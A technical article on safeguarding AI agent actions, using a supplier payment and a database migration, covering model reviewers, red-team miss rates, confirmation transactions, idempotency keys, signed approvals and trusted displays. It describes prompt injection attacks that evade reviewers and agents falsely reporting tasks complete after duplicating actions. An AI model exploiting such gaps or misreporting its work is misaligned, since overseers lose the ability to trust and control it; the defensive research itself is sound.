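Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode, perhaps based on the task, and because a model graded the harm.

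### A filter without a guarantee

Unlike a written rule, a model reviewer has some chance of missing each bad request, and an attacker can try again with different wording. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, attacked the reviewing model with synthetic examples. After improvements, the model missed 7 percent of them. If each attempt had an independent 7 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 20 percent in three attempts (1 − 0.93³) and 52 percent in ten. Real attempts aren't independent, and the limit on repeated blocks helps, but the risk still grows with the number of attempts.

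Perfect test results don't remove this problem. Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tried 72 attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and all 720 attempts failed. If the 72 attacks were a random sample, up to about 4 percent of all such attacks could still work. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against the newer Claude models only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so the result is little evidence of how well the reviewer catches attacks.

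Wang and colleagues point out that planted text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate a reviewing model. Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding tool results from the reviewer, but this leaves the reviewer with less context. For example, it can't tell whether a job number came from a real query or the agent invented it.

The company with 140 requests a day can use these measurements for a rough estimate. Over 50 working weeks of five days, it gets 35,000 requests, 50 of them harmful. The estimate below uses the testers' catch rate of 13.6 percent, the model's miss rate of 17 percent and false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, and the 46 percent of flagged actions that Yan's participants approved. These rates come from coding or everyday tasks, so the rates for payments could be quite different.

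| Arrangement | Requests a person reads | Harmful requests stopped, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides on everything | 35,000 | 7 |
| A model decides, and its refusals are final | 0 | 41 or 42 |
| A model flags requests, and a person decides on those | about 180 | 22 |

If the model's refusals are final, it also blocks about 140 harmless requests a year, and somebody has to deal with the suppliers who don't get paid. If a person decides on the flagged requests instead, she reads fewer than four a week, and almost one in four is harmful instead of one in 700. That should help her stay alert, but by Yan's figures she would still release nearly half of the harmful ones. The system should therefore show her the model's reason for each flag and require more than a click to release a request.

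Every arrangement in the table lets some harmful requests through, so none of them can replace a hard limit. A model reviewer's verdict, like a classifier's score in a policy rule, should be able to hold a request back but not approve it. For the 48,000-euro payment, the policy engine would still require a manager's approval, and the model could attach a warning or stop the payment before she sees it. Anthropic likewise advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include the migration.

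That advice assumes a careful reviewer. None of these experiments tested a finance manager who gets three large payments a day, knows the suppliers and is responsible for the money. She may do far better than 13.6 percent, but the company can't tell from her approval rate. It can borrow Anthropic's method and occasionally plant a false request, such as a payment to an account that doesn't match the contract, with the executor set to refuse it whatever she clicks. If she catches 45 out of 50, her true catch rate is probably between 79 and 96 percent. If she catches only ten, the company needs to send her fewer requests or give her better information. A second reviewer would help only if that person checks the payment independently.

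## Confirmation transactions that bind approval to one exact change

Even if a manager checks the 48,000-euro payment carefully, she may not control what the bank receives, because the account, the amount or the state of the invoice may change after she clicks "approve". A confirmation transaction ties her approval to one exact change and checks, just before that change takes effect, that the facts behind it still hold. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a similar requirement already in European rules for remote payments. The authorization code must be linked to the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. Many agent systems have no such link, and some released products have applied an approval for one action to a different one.

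### From intent to receipt

UT Austin's slides describe a sequence of six steps, which looks like this for the payment:

1. Prepare: a trusted program turns the agent's proposal into an intent, a complete description of the change, without executing anything.
2. Validate: the program checks the intent against the company's records and rules.
3. Approve: the manager reads the intent, and the system stores her approval together with the intent's digest.
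4. Recheck: just before paying, the executor confirms that the approval is still valid and that the facts it relied on haven't changed.
5. Commit: the executor uses up the approval and makes the payment once.
6. Record: the executor stores a receipt of what happened.

The intent has to contain everything that determines the effect. "Settle this month's invoices" is a goal, and an agent that received approval for it would choose the suppliers and amounts afterwards. For the payment, the intent could be:

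```
operation        pay_supplier
proposal         P-731
supplier         S-1042
payee_account    account ending in 4417
payer_account    main euro account
amount           48,000.00 EUR
invoice          20917, file digest b21f...
must_still_hold  supplier record is at version 7
                 invoice 20917 is unpaid
                 no other payment for invoice 20917 is in progress
```

The program must write these fields in a fixed order and format before computing the digest. Otherwise "48000" and "48,000.00" would produce different digests for the same payment.

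The approval is a separate record with five fields:

| Field | Value for the payment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | the digest of the intent above | ties the approval to this payment |
| Approver | the manager, as identified by her sign-in | lets the executor check that she may approve this amount |
| Issue time | Tuesday 14:00 | shows which rules and limits applied when she decided |
| Expiry | Tuesday 14:15 | stops anyone from using the approval later |
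| Nonce | a random value that occurs only once | stops anyone from using the approval twice |

The 15-minute limit comes from UT Austin's sample code. It starts when the manager approves, so she can still take two days to decide. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky argues for similarly short limits, such as five minutes for a narrowly defined action, because an approval that lasts for a whole login session could also cover a later payment.

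*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol for checking who may authorize a transaction. The approver approves "a digest, not a screen", and the approval is valid only for that digest. It leaves the agent's standing permissions unchanged, so the next payment faces the same limits. Because people can't read a digest, the rule protects the approver only if trusted code builds the approval screen from the intent that produced the digest.

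In pseudocode, the sequence is:

```
intent = prepare(proposal)
validate(intent)
approval = ask_manager(intent)

begin transaction
  require now() < approval.expires_at
  require digest(intent) == approval.digest
  require may_approve(approval.approver, intent)
  require all_true(intent.must_still_hold)
  require mark_used(approval.nonce)     # fails if already used
  save_attempt(intent, key = "P-731")
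commit

reply = bank.pay(intent, key = "P-731")
save_receipt(intent, approval, reply)
```

The indented lines form one database transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. If two copies of the executor start at the same time, only one can mark the nonce as used, and the other stops before it contacts the bank.

### When the bank details change after approval

Suppose the manager approves the payment at 14:00. At 14:06 a colleague receives an email sent in the supplier's name and enters a new account number in the supplier database, changing the record from version 7 to version 8. The executor starts at 14:10.

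The queue record for P-731 names the supplier but not the account. An executor that looked up the account at this point would pay an account the manager had never seen, and its records would show a valid approval. With the confirmation transaction, the executor finds version 8 where the intent requires version 7, and stops. The program then has to prepare a new intent with the new account and resubmit it to the policy engine, which denies it under the 14-day rule on changed bank details.

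Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a fact and then acts on it after it has changed. Without the `must_still_hold` list, which protects against changes outside the request, the executor would have paid the old account, which the supplier might have closed. The 15-minute expiry wouldn't have prevented this, since only ten minutes had passed. The digest wouldn't have either, because it only protects against changes to the request, and the intent was unchanged.

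Somebody has to decide what goes on that list. If it includes the version number of the supplier's record, the manager has to approve the same payment again after a colleague corrects the supplier's phone number. Comparing only the account number avoids this but misses other changes that might matter, such as a note that the supplier is under investigation. For the migration, the list could include the script's digest, the table's current structure and the number of addresses in formats the script doesn't handle, which should be zero.

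UT Austin recommends that the program stop when a recheck fails and return the reason, the current state and a new intent that it has prepared but not executed. The manager can then see what changed without investigating. The program should never apply the old approval to the new facts.

Researchers have only recently begun to study this problem in agents. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) present what they describe as the first study, with a benchmark of 66 user tasks. They rewrote prompts, monitored the checked state for changes and fused tools, but all three measures together reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities in executed runs only from 12 to 8 percent. A review of research on coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found just two papers on the subject. The second reported that the problem was common in ten open-source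 browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

Rechecking later shortens the gap between the check and the change, but closing it requires the system to do both in a single step. The company can lock the supplier record in its own database until the executor has saved the payment attempt, so any edit comes either before the check or after the attempt. For facts stored in an outside system, only that system can make the check at the moment of the change.

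### Revalidation at the provider's commit

In the *AID-Guard* protocol (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026), the user first approves a closed list of exact actions. A gateway reserves one use of the approval, issues a permission for one request, and marks that permission as claimed when the executor is about to act. The system then reloads the stored request, so a component can't change the action by altering its own copy. If the approval depends on something that can change at the provider (the outside service that carries out the action), the provider must enforce a condition on it. For example, it might edit a document only if the document still has the version number that the user approved.

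The researchers tested a prototype by changing one element at a time, such as the request, the session or the credential. They made 11 changes before the action, and none led to an unauthorized effect. In two more tests they altered the records after the action, and the altered records failed verification both times. They also ran 210 trials in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company, and every trial ended as they had specified in advance. When they removed the check at commit, a substituted request and a change of state both produced unsafe effects, so the check seems to provide the protection.

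AID-Guard was also tested under the assumption that an attacker controlled the agent completely. It blocked all 44 harmful call sequences the attacker submitted and allowed all 44 matching legitimate ones.

Exact approval made the agents much less useful in another test, on tasks from AgentDojo. An agent based on DeepSeek completed 20 of 48 normal tasks with AID-Guard and 41 without it, and one based on Qwen completed 25 with it and 42 without it. The approved actions came from the benchmark's reference solutions, and most of the additional failures happened because the agent called a permitted function with arguments that differed from the approved ones. A confirmation transaction should cause fewer failures, because the approved action comes from the agent's own proposal, but the manager has to read each proposal.

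AID-Guard also raised the median time for an action from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds, which hardly matters for a payment that has waited hours for a manager. A more important limitation is that Tong and colleagues tested the full protocol on one trusted computer, with a declared list of routes to the provider. AID-Guard doesn't discover routes missing from that list, so credentials and connections still need to be inspected, as with any other approval boundary.

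### Comparing actual changes with approved ones

A request can match its approval exactly and still cause changes that nobody approved. Databases often contain triggers, which are programs that run automatically when data changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example in which a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database makes the change and reports success, but a trigger also inserts a notification that the company didn't approve.

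Their system, EffectMatch, compares results. Let A be the collection of changes that the company approved and E the collection that the action produced, counting repeated changes separately. The outcome is one of three:

- exact, if the system has established that E is complete and E = A
- diverged, if E is complete and E ≠ A
- indeterminate, if the system can't establish that E is complete

With a PostgreSQL database, EffectMatch first checks that it can observe or block every way the command could make a lasting change. It locks the relevant tables and runs the command inside an open transaction, where the changes are still provisional. It then collects every write, including those made by triggers, and compares them with A. If they match exactly, EffectMatch rechecks that the approval and the database settings are unchanged, then commits. Otherwise it rolls everything back, and invoice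 4711 remains "pending".

This would suit the migration, because a reviewer can't predict its losses from the script. The team would approve a result, such as all 212,000 addresses in the old column appearing in the new table, the old column disappearing and nothing else changing. If the script skips 1,900 addresses in production, the comparison fails before any data is lost. The tables stay locked meanwhile, which could interrupt service if the copying takes several minutes. The PostgreSQL version accepts only supported row changes and preregistered operations, so deleting a column would need extra work. Some databases, including MySQL, commit structural changes immediately, so those changes can't be held back for inspection.

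Zhang and colleagues wrote the approved results for 12 shopping, support and travel tasks before running them, using the request, the initial data and the business rules. They then introduced faults, such as a missing write or an altered value, which produced wrong results in 39 combinations of task and fault. They ran each combination three times. EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results and preserved all 36 clean runs. A conventional workflow that cancels when a tool reports an error accepted all 117 wrong results because no tool had reported an error.

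A larger test used 206 public tasks, again with three runs of each variant. EffectMatch preserved all 618 clean runs and committed none of the wrong results, while direct execution committed 492. The approved results came from an earlier clean run of each task, so the test shows that the comparison works when the correct result is already known, but not that a company could specify that result beforehand. For a payment, specifying it means filling in a few fields. For a complicated database change, it may take as much work as the change itself, and the agent can't do it alone because it might make the same mistake in both.

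More careful review beforehand can't replace this comparison. The researchers built 38 pairs of cases in which the information available before execution was identical, but one case in each pair had a hidden effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the reviewer, approved both cases in eight pairs and held back both in the other 30, preventing 30 hidden effects but also holding back 30 harmless actions. Any reviewer with the same information would face this trade-off. Comparing the results told the two cases apart in all 38 pairs. The comparison added about a millisecond to a typical task in local tests, excluding any delay from a remote service.

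### Lost replies and duplicate payments

The executor might send the payment and receive no reply. The request may never have reached the bank, it may still be on its way, or the bank may have paid and its reply got lost. If the executor sends the request again, the supplier could be paid twice, for a total of 96,000 euros. If it gives up, the supplier may receive nothing.

A cautious program checks whether the payment appears in the bank's records and resends it only if it doesn't. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well nine models do this in 25,930 runs, using simulated services for billing, email, deployment and similar work. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5 percent of cases, because they usually checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56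 percent of cases.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this second problem. Suppose the bank never received the request. A procedure that always gets the supplier paid must then resend the request within some time T. Now suppose the request is only delayed and executes after more than T. Until it executes, the executor has the same information as in the first case, a timeout and no payment in the records, so it resends the request and the supplier gets paid twice.

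Waiting helps if the bank guarantees that it will process or discard every request within a known time. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking produced exactly one action in 99 percent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour produced that result in only 84 percent of runs.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the executor sends with the request. The service carries out at most one request with a given key and returns the original result for any repeat, so the executor can resend until it gets a reply. When Li's simulated services accepted keys for every action, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. In all the remaining cases, the agent had sent its first request without a key or used a different key for the retry, in one case by adding "-retry1" to the original key.

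The executor should therefore create the key itself and store it before the first attempt, as the pseudocode does with "P-731". This also removes a drawback of Agenra's approach, in which a failed call uses up the permission and somebody has to grant another. The nonce lets the executor create one payment attempt, which it can then repeat safely by using the key. The programmer also has to check the libraries the executor uses for automatic retries. In Li's tests, automatic retries hidden from the agent cut the share of runs with exactly one action from 72 to 50 percent.

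In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. If a program recomputed this key for a retry in the next interval, it would get a different key and might pay twice. Two genuine payments with the same contents in the same interval would get the same key, and the bank would make only one. A key based on the proposal's number avoids both problems.

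Their method also covers services that don't accept keys. After an unclear reply, the program waits, then checks whether the intended result exists. If the answer is "false", it resends the request, and if the answer is "unknown", it keeps waiting. The check has to cover the whole result, since an invoice entry might exist but lack its amount. This approach reduced duplicates in simulations with one small model, but Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that a small risk remains without a key.

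Idempotency keys don't prevent a duplicate payment if someone approves the same invoice twice. Suppose the bank's reply is lost and the manager approves a new proposal for the invoice. The new payment has its own key, so the bank treats it as unrelated to the first. AID-Guard prevents this by keeping the original reservation until the outcome is certain. It allows a replacement only after the provider has confirmed that the first request had no effect and will reject it if it arrives later. None of 30 trials with Stripe produced a duplicate payment. In each trial, the researchers cancelled the first payment, confirmed that Stripe refused a late attempt to complete it, and then made one replacement.

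If a provider can't give such a confirmation, AID-Guard leaves the payment marked as uncertain and blocks both retries and replacements. For P-731, someone would have to call the bank. This is slow, but the intent's last condition, that no other payment for the invoice is in progress, is meant for this situation. Keys can also expire. Resend, an email service the researchers also tested, keeps them for 24 hours, so a retry two days later might send a second message.

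### Receipts

The agent's own report is a poor record of what it did. In Li's tests, agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

The program fills in UT Austin's receipt in three stages. Before the action, it stores the intent, the observed state, the expected effects and how to undo them. During execution, it adds the approver, the nonce, the results of the recheck and the credential's scope. Afterwards, it adds the provider's reference numbers and the observed effects. For P-731, these are the bank's transaction number and the amount that left the account, which the accounts department can compare with the bank statement. Tsipursky would also store which version of the transaction the approver saw, but not the raw images from a face scan.

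A missing receipt doesn't prove that nothing happened, because the executor may have crashed after paying. AID-Guard reports such a history as incomplete and never treats it as permission to retry. In an experiment with EffectMatch, researchers stopped the program 90 times after it had saved a correct result but before it had recorded its decision. The system blocked all dependent work each time. This avoids building on an unconfirmed result, but somebody has to reconcile the records before the work can continue.

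### When the remote system has no prepare step

EffectMatch can hold back a database change because the database supports doing so. Many outside services act as soon as they receive a request, so EffectMatch can compare the result with the approved change only afterwards. In a test with GitHub, it detected all 40 cases in which an issue's title differed from the approved one and stopped the next step, but the wrong titles stayed in place.

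Some services can instead hold an action as a draft. An email program can save a message without sending it, and many business bank accounts let a program enter a payment that waits for release. The executor can create the draft, read it back, compare it with the intent and release it if they match. The agent must not be able to edit the draft before release, or the time-of-check to time-of-use problem returns.

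If there are no drafts, the executor could schedule the supplier payment for the next morning. This delay can help only if a program or a person compares the bank's list of pending payments with the approved intents overnight and cancels any that don't match. A late cancellation may arrive just as the bank releases the payment. Tong and colleagues sent Stripe simultaneous requests to confirm and cancel a payment 30 times, and Stripe cancelled the payment every time, but another provider might behave differently.

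The last option is compensation, a new action that counteracts the first, such as a refund or a correcting email. It rarely restores the original situation. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer still paid twice. If the 48,000 euros have gone to a fraudster, the company can only ask the bank to try to recover them. EffectMatch requires a new approval for any compensation, which is sensible because a refund is also a payment and can go to the wrong account.

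Compensation is easier if the team plans for it before the original action. Restoring a backup after the migration would bring back the lost addresses but erase everything customers had changed since the backup. If the script only copies the addresses, the team can recover any missing ones from the old column until it deletes that column a month later under a separate approval.

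## Signed commands that the receiving system verifies

In a confirmation transaction, the executor compares the payment with an approval record in the company's database. Anyone who can write such a record, including a database administrator or an attacker who has taken over the queue program's server, can cause a payment. If the manager instead signs the payment with a key that only she can use, the executor can check her approval without relying on the database, the queue program or the agent's harness. Someone who changes P-731 to "approved" in the database still can't get it paid, because they can't produce her signature.

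The signature only helps if some system checks it before acting. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a standard for signed approvals and grades deployments by where this check happens. In a "strong" deployment, the system that makes the change, such as the bank's payment system, verifies the approval itself. In a "standard" one, a program between the agent and the credential verifies it, and anyone who controls that program's code can bypass the check. In a "basic" one, no check blocks actions, and the signatures are used only for later audits.

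The example company has a standard deployment, because its bank accepts any payment from the executor's credential and never receives the manager's signature. Some banks do check individual signatures. Companies in Germany, France and several other countries send payment files using EBICS, a protocol that lets a bank require signatures from particular employees before it executes a file.

### From the payment to the signature

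JSON, a common text format for records such as the payment, lets a program list the fields in any order and add spaces, so one payment could have many digests. RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, removes this freedom. It sorts the field names, drops unnecessary spaces, and fixes how programs write numbers and special characters. A shortened version of the supplier payment then looks like this:

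```
{"action":"pay_supplier","amount":"48000.00","currency":"EUR","invoice":"20917","payee_account":"...4417","supplier":"S-1042"}
```

The scheme standardizes a record's form but not its meaning, so the programs still have to agree on how to write the amount. If they don't, the executor refuses a valid approval, but no money is misdirected. Duplicate fields are more dangerous because the approval screen might show the first of two `payee_account` fields while the executor pays the second. Schrock therefore requires verifiers to reject records with duplicate fields.

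The digest of the payment goes into a second record, the authorization context, which also contains the approver, expiry time and nonce, as in a confirmation transaction, plus an audience and a policy digest. The audience is the address of the system that should accept the approval. The policy digest identifies the exact version of the company's rules under which the manager decided.

She signs with WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys and hardware security keys. In an ordinary sign-in, the website sends a random value called a challenge, and the user's device signs it to prove that it holds the right private key. Schrock's protocol uses the digest of the authorization context as the challenge. The random nonce in the context keeps the challenge unpredictable. For the payment, the steps are:

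1. The queue program sends the full payment and the context to the manager's approval app.
2. The app computes both digests itself and displays the payment.
3. When she chooses "approve", the app asks her device to sign, with the context's digest as the challenge.
4. The device checks her fingerprint or PIN and signs.
5. The app returns the signature and the signed data, which the queue program passes to the executor.

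In symbols, with H for SHA-256, C for canonicalization and ‖ for joining two pieces of data:

```
action_digest  = H(C(payment))
context_digest = H(C(context))            context contains action_digest
challenge      = context_digest
signed_data    = device_data ‖ H(client_data)   client_data contains challenge
```

The browser or phone writes the client data, which includes the address of the page that requested the signature. The device data includes a flag that shows whether the device checked a fingerprint or PIN. Changing the payment changes every value computed from it, so the signature no longer matches.

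### What the executor checks

The executor starts from the payment it is about to make, not from a digest that somebody sent with it, and works through these checks:

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| The payment produces the digest in the signed context | a new account or amount after signing |
| The context's digest equals the signed challenge | a signature from an ordinary sign-in or another approval |
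| The signature matches the public key on file for the manager | a forged approval |
| The device checked a fingerprint or PIN | a thief who has only the device |
| The current time is within the approval's limits | an old approval |
| The audience is the executor's own address | an approval meant for the test system |
| The policy digest matches the current rules | an approval under rules that have since changed |
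| The manager may approve this amount and didn't propose it | an approval without authority |
| Nobody has used the nonce | a second payment from one approval |

The executor must have its own copies of the public key and the audience. If it accepted a public key sent with the command, an attacker could create a key pair, sign a false payment and include the matching public key.

Enforcing one-time use of a nonce requires an online record of used nonces, because a copied signature is as valid as the original. If the company ran two executors with separate records, each could make the payment once. Schrock therefore promises one-time use only among executors that share a record.

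The check returns "satisfied", "refuse" or "indeterminate". "Indeterminate" means that the executor couldn't get something it needed, such as the current list of keys, and should not pay. The executor may also have to refuse after "satisfied". Schrock writes that "A receipt is evidence, not authorization", meaning that the signature shows what the manager approved, but the company's rules must also allow the payment. If the company put the supplier under investigation five minutes after the manager signed, the signature is still valid, but the executor should refuse.

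A manager who rejects a payment also signs the rejection. Otherwise, someone could delete it from the database and claim she never answered.

### Enrolling, losing and revoking keys

The executor now depends on its list of public keys. An administrator who can't forge the manager's signature may still be able to add his own key under her name and approve payments with it. The company has to protect this list at least as carefully as the bank credential.

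Schrock's approver directory lists each person's public key, roles and period of validity. The company signs the directory with its own key, because whoever runs the approval service should not also decide which keys are valid. If the service does maintain the directory, a company administrator or several existing approvers must countersign each new entry. An executor should trust a directory signed only by the service no more than a message from the service reporting that the manager approved. The signature can't show that a key belongs to the right person, so someone has to confirm this at enrolment, for instance by meeting her.

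The protocol distinguishes three ways to hold a private key. Schrock recommends a phone or security key that signs only after a fingerprint or PIN check. A key stored in software is weaker, especially if a coding agent runs on the same laptop with its owner's access, because the agent may be able to use the key. In the weakest arrangement, the approval service holds the key and signs on the manager's behalf after she logs in. The service could then approve payments without her, which signatures were supposed to prevent.

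The manager should enrol a second device beforehand and keep it somewhere safe in case she loses her phone. Otherwise the company would have to enrol a new key in a hurry, and a fraudster could call the help desk posing as her and ask for the same thing. Many passkeys synchronize between devices through a cloud account. This makes a lost phone less of a problem, but someone who takes over the account may get the key. WebAuthn reports whether a key can synchronize, so the company can refuse such keys for large payments.

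When the manager replaces her key, the directory keeps the old entry with an end date, so auditors can still verify her earlier approvals. Because a key can be stolen, the executor should also check its current status before acting. Suppose an approval is signed with her key at 14:00, she reports her phone missing at 14:05, and the executor starts at 14:10. An offline check succeeds because the key was valid at 14:00. Schrock warns that such a check can't detect a later revocation and shouldn't be described as proof that an approval is currently valid. The executor should look up the key, find that it has been revoked, and refuse. This will sometimes block a genuine approval, but the phone may have gone missing before 14:00, and the manager can sign again with her second device.

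### Signatures by agents and by people

An agent can also sign its requests with its own private key. The signature shows where a request came from, but not that a person wanted the action. If a false invoice leads the accounts agent to propose a payment to a fraudster, the agent's signature on the proposal is still valid.

*Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of signed records that are easy to confuse. A delegation receipt shows that an agent may act for someone, a policy receipt shows that a rule permits an action, and a human-authorization receipt shows that a named person approved a specific action. An executor that requires a human-authorization receipt should reject the other two, even if their signatures are valid. Similarly, in EBICS, an employee or program with only a "transport" signature can deliver a payment file to the bank, but the bank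 won't execute it until people with authority over the account have signed.

When agents pass work to one another, it is harder to trace a request back to a person. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a signed token that starts with a person's authorization and gets a new entry each time one agent delegates to another. Every signature covers all the earlier entries, so nobody can remove or alter one without detection. Any recipient can check the chain offline with the issuer's public key and the current session's identifier.

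HDP helps an auditor reconstruct who delegated what, but it is not an approval boundary. The person authorizes a purpose in free text, such as "settle this month's invoices", and the token is valid for 24 hours by default. Each application must decide for itself whether an action fits that purpose. If planted text tricks an agent into recording a false summary of its own action, the protocol can't detect it. In version 0.1, every signature uses the issuer's key, so a signature doesn't prove which agent added an entry. Dalugoda, whose company Helixar develops HDP, plans separate keys for the next version.

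Signed requests from agents are still rare. Dalugoda cites a 2025 survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. In the payment example, signed requests would let the queue program tell the accounts agent from an impostor, but the executor would still need the manager's signature.

### Dynamic linking in European payment rules

Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which implements part of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, requires a remote payment's authorization code to be linked to its amount and payee. The regulation calls this dynamic linking, and banks have had to apply it since September 2019. They must also confirm that the code they accept matches what the customer agreed to. For a batch of payments, the code must cover the total amount and the specified payees.

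The code can be a public-key signature, or it can be computed from a shared secret. For example, a bank can give the customer's device a secret and keep a copy, and both can compute the code from the secret, the amount and the payee. The bank can verify this code but can't use it to prove to an outsider that the customer approved the payment, because the bank could have computed it itself. With a public-key signature, an auditor or the supplier can check the approval without trusting the company that received it.

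The rule covers only the amount and the payee. A manager who signs the whole intent also approves the invoice, so nobody can reuse her approval for a different invoice from the same supplier for the same amount. Article 17 of the regulation lets banks skip customer authentication for some payment systems that only businesses use, if the authorities are satisfied that those systems are secure enough. A payment the executor sends through such a system may therefore reach the bank without dynamic linking, so the company has to do its own.

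Article 5 also requires banks to protect the information they display to the customer, from when the code is created until it is used. Without this protection, a customer could see one payment and authorize another.

### What the approver sees

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Several people had to sign each transfer from the affected wallet with their own hardware devices. They prepared and reviewed transfers on an outside supplier's web page, which the attackers had altered. The page displayed a routine transfer, while the devices received a different transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The devices showed the real transaction, but in a form that was hard for a person to interpret.

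All the signatures were genuine, and the blockchain verified them correctly. Requiring several signers didn't help because they all relied on the same page. Schrock calls this kind of attack the most serious risk in the protocol, because a signature proves which data the approver's key signed but not what her screen showed.

A trusted display addresses this problem. It is an approval screen that trusted code builds from the action itself, not from the agent's description. For the payment, the approval app should receive the exact text it will hash and show the supplier, account, amount and invoice from that text. The app should be separate from the queue program, so an attacker who controls the queue can't also change the screen.

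WebAuthn alone doesn't provide such a display, because the phone's fingerprint prompt typically names the website but not the payment. An attacker who controlled the company's sign-in page could therefore use a payment's digest as the challenge for what looked like an ordinary login. The company can reduce this risk by giving approvals their own web address and keys, because WebAuthn ties each key to one site. For online purchases, Secure Payment Confirmation, a web specification that builds on WebAuthn, has the browser itself show the payee and amount and include both in the signed data.

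Schrock requires more protection as the stakes rise. The app must always build its screen from the text it hashes. For high-value actions, the policy digest must also cover the screen's layout template, so nobody can secretly change it to hide the account number. Above a threshold the company sets, the most important details must also appear on a second screen that the approval service's operator doesn't control. For the payment, the executor could send the amount and account number straight to an app on the manager's phone while she reviews the request on her computer. An attacker would then have to alter both screens, though she has to compare them to notice a mismatch.

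The agent's explanation can also mislead the manager. The protocol lets an agent attach a reason of up to 280 characters, such as "Exceeds my single-action limit; new beneficiary." The manager's signature covers this text, so an auditor can later see what the agent told her. But a fraudulent invoice may have influenced the wording, so the app must mark the reason as untrusted and keep it separate from the payment details.

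An executor can also require signed evidence that the approval app produced its display text from the exact action. This catches a queue program that supplies its own description. The evidence doesn't prove that the text reached the screen or that the manager understood it. For the migration, the signed action should include both the script and the expected result.

### The Verifiable Action Card

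In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built and tested a trusted display for a web browser that an agent operates. They assume that an attacker controls the web page and may also have fooled the model, so neither the page nor the model is allowed to supply the text of an approval request.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft", but hidden fields in the form would make the site send 5,000 to the attacker. A conventional confirmation copies the button's label, so the user is asked to approve "Save draft". The confirmation card instead shows the action, recipient and amount from the form's fields. The browser displays the card outside the page, where the page's code can't change it, and makes "Deny" the default. Just before sending the form, the browser compares the recipient and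 amount with those on the card and stops if either has changed.

The benchmark has 24 scenarios, 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. The main results come from 293 trials with five models:

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

Without confirmation, attacks succeeded 68 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. With the card, none succeeded against any of these models, or against GPT-4.1 in a separate set of trials. The success rate stayed at zero when the researchers stopped marking page text as untrusted in the model's input, so the protection seems to come from the check on the action rather than from better behaviour by the model.

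However, scripts took the place of users. One denied every action that the card flagged as high-risk. The other, used with the conventional confirmation, denied an action only if its label contained an alarming word that didn't fit the task. The software therefore flagged every attack in the benchmark, but the zero doesn't show that users would have refused them. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, most testers approved a dangerous command that was plainly visible.

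The benchmark is also small. If the trials were spread evenly, about 40 of them tested an attack against the card. Even if 40 independent trials produced no successes, the true success rate could be as high as 7 percent, and these trials weren't independent because they repeated the same 13 attacks. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence, so other attackers might find cases that the card doesn't cover.

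Its rule for flagging actions would not suit the accounts agent. The card warns about any amount or outside recipient that the user's instruction doesn't mention, which works for "pay Alice 20 dollars". But when the accounts agent is told to settle the month's invoices, it gets the amounts from the invoices, so every payment would trigger a warning and the manager would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The company should compare each payment with its supplier records instead.

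The card also has to infer what a web form will do from its fields. It recognizes a recipient by the field's name, such as "iban" or "payee", or because the value is an email address, so it could miss an account number in a field with an unusual name. A structured proposal avoids this because the company defines the fields. In the final comparison, Irshad and colleagues compare amounts by their digits, and an implementation that simply removed punctuation would treat 480.00 and 48,000 as equal. A digest of the canonical payment would avoid this problem and cover every field instead of two.

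### Protocols that could carry the approval

A company can use an existing protocol for these approvals. The protocols differ mainly in whether a person approves the exact action and in whose signature the receiving system checks.

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets a program have a company's login server contact a user on another device. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) adds structured details to a CIBA request, such as an amount and an account number. For the payment, the executor would send these details to the login server, which would show them on the manager's phone. After she approved, the server would issue an access token containing the same details, and the payment system would check the token before paying. The executor should make the request itself because the server issues the token to the program that requested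 it. The payment system also has to reject a token that has already been used, since access tokens normally work until they expire.

This combination fits systems that many companies already have, and the login server can block an employee immediately. But the token contains the server's signature rather than the manager's. Schrock points out that Rich Authorization Requests don't provide a named person's signature on the exact action that can be verified offline. An attacker who took over the login server could issue tokens for payments the manager had never seen.

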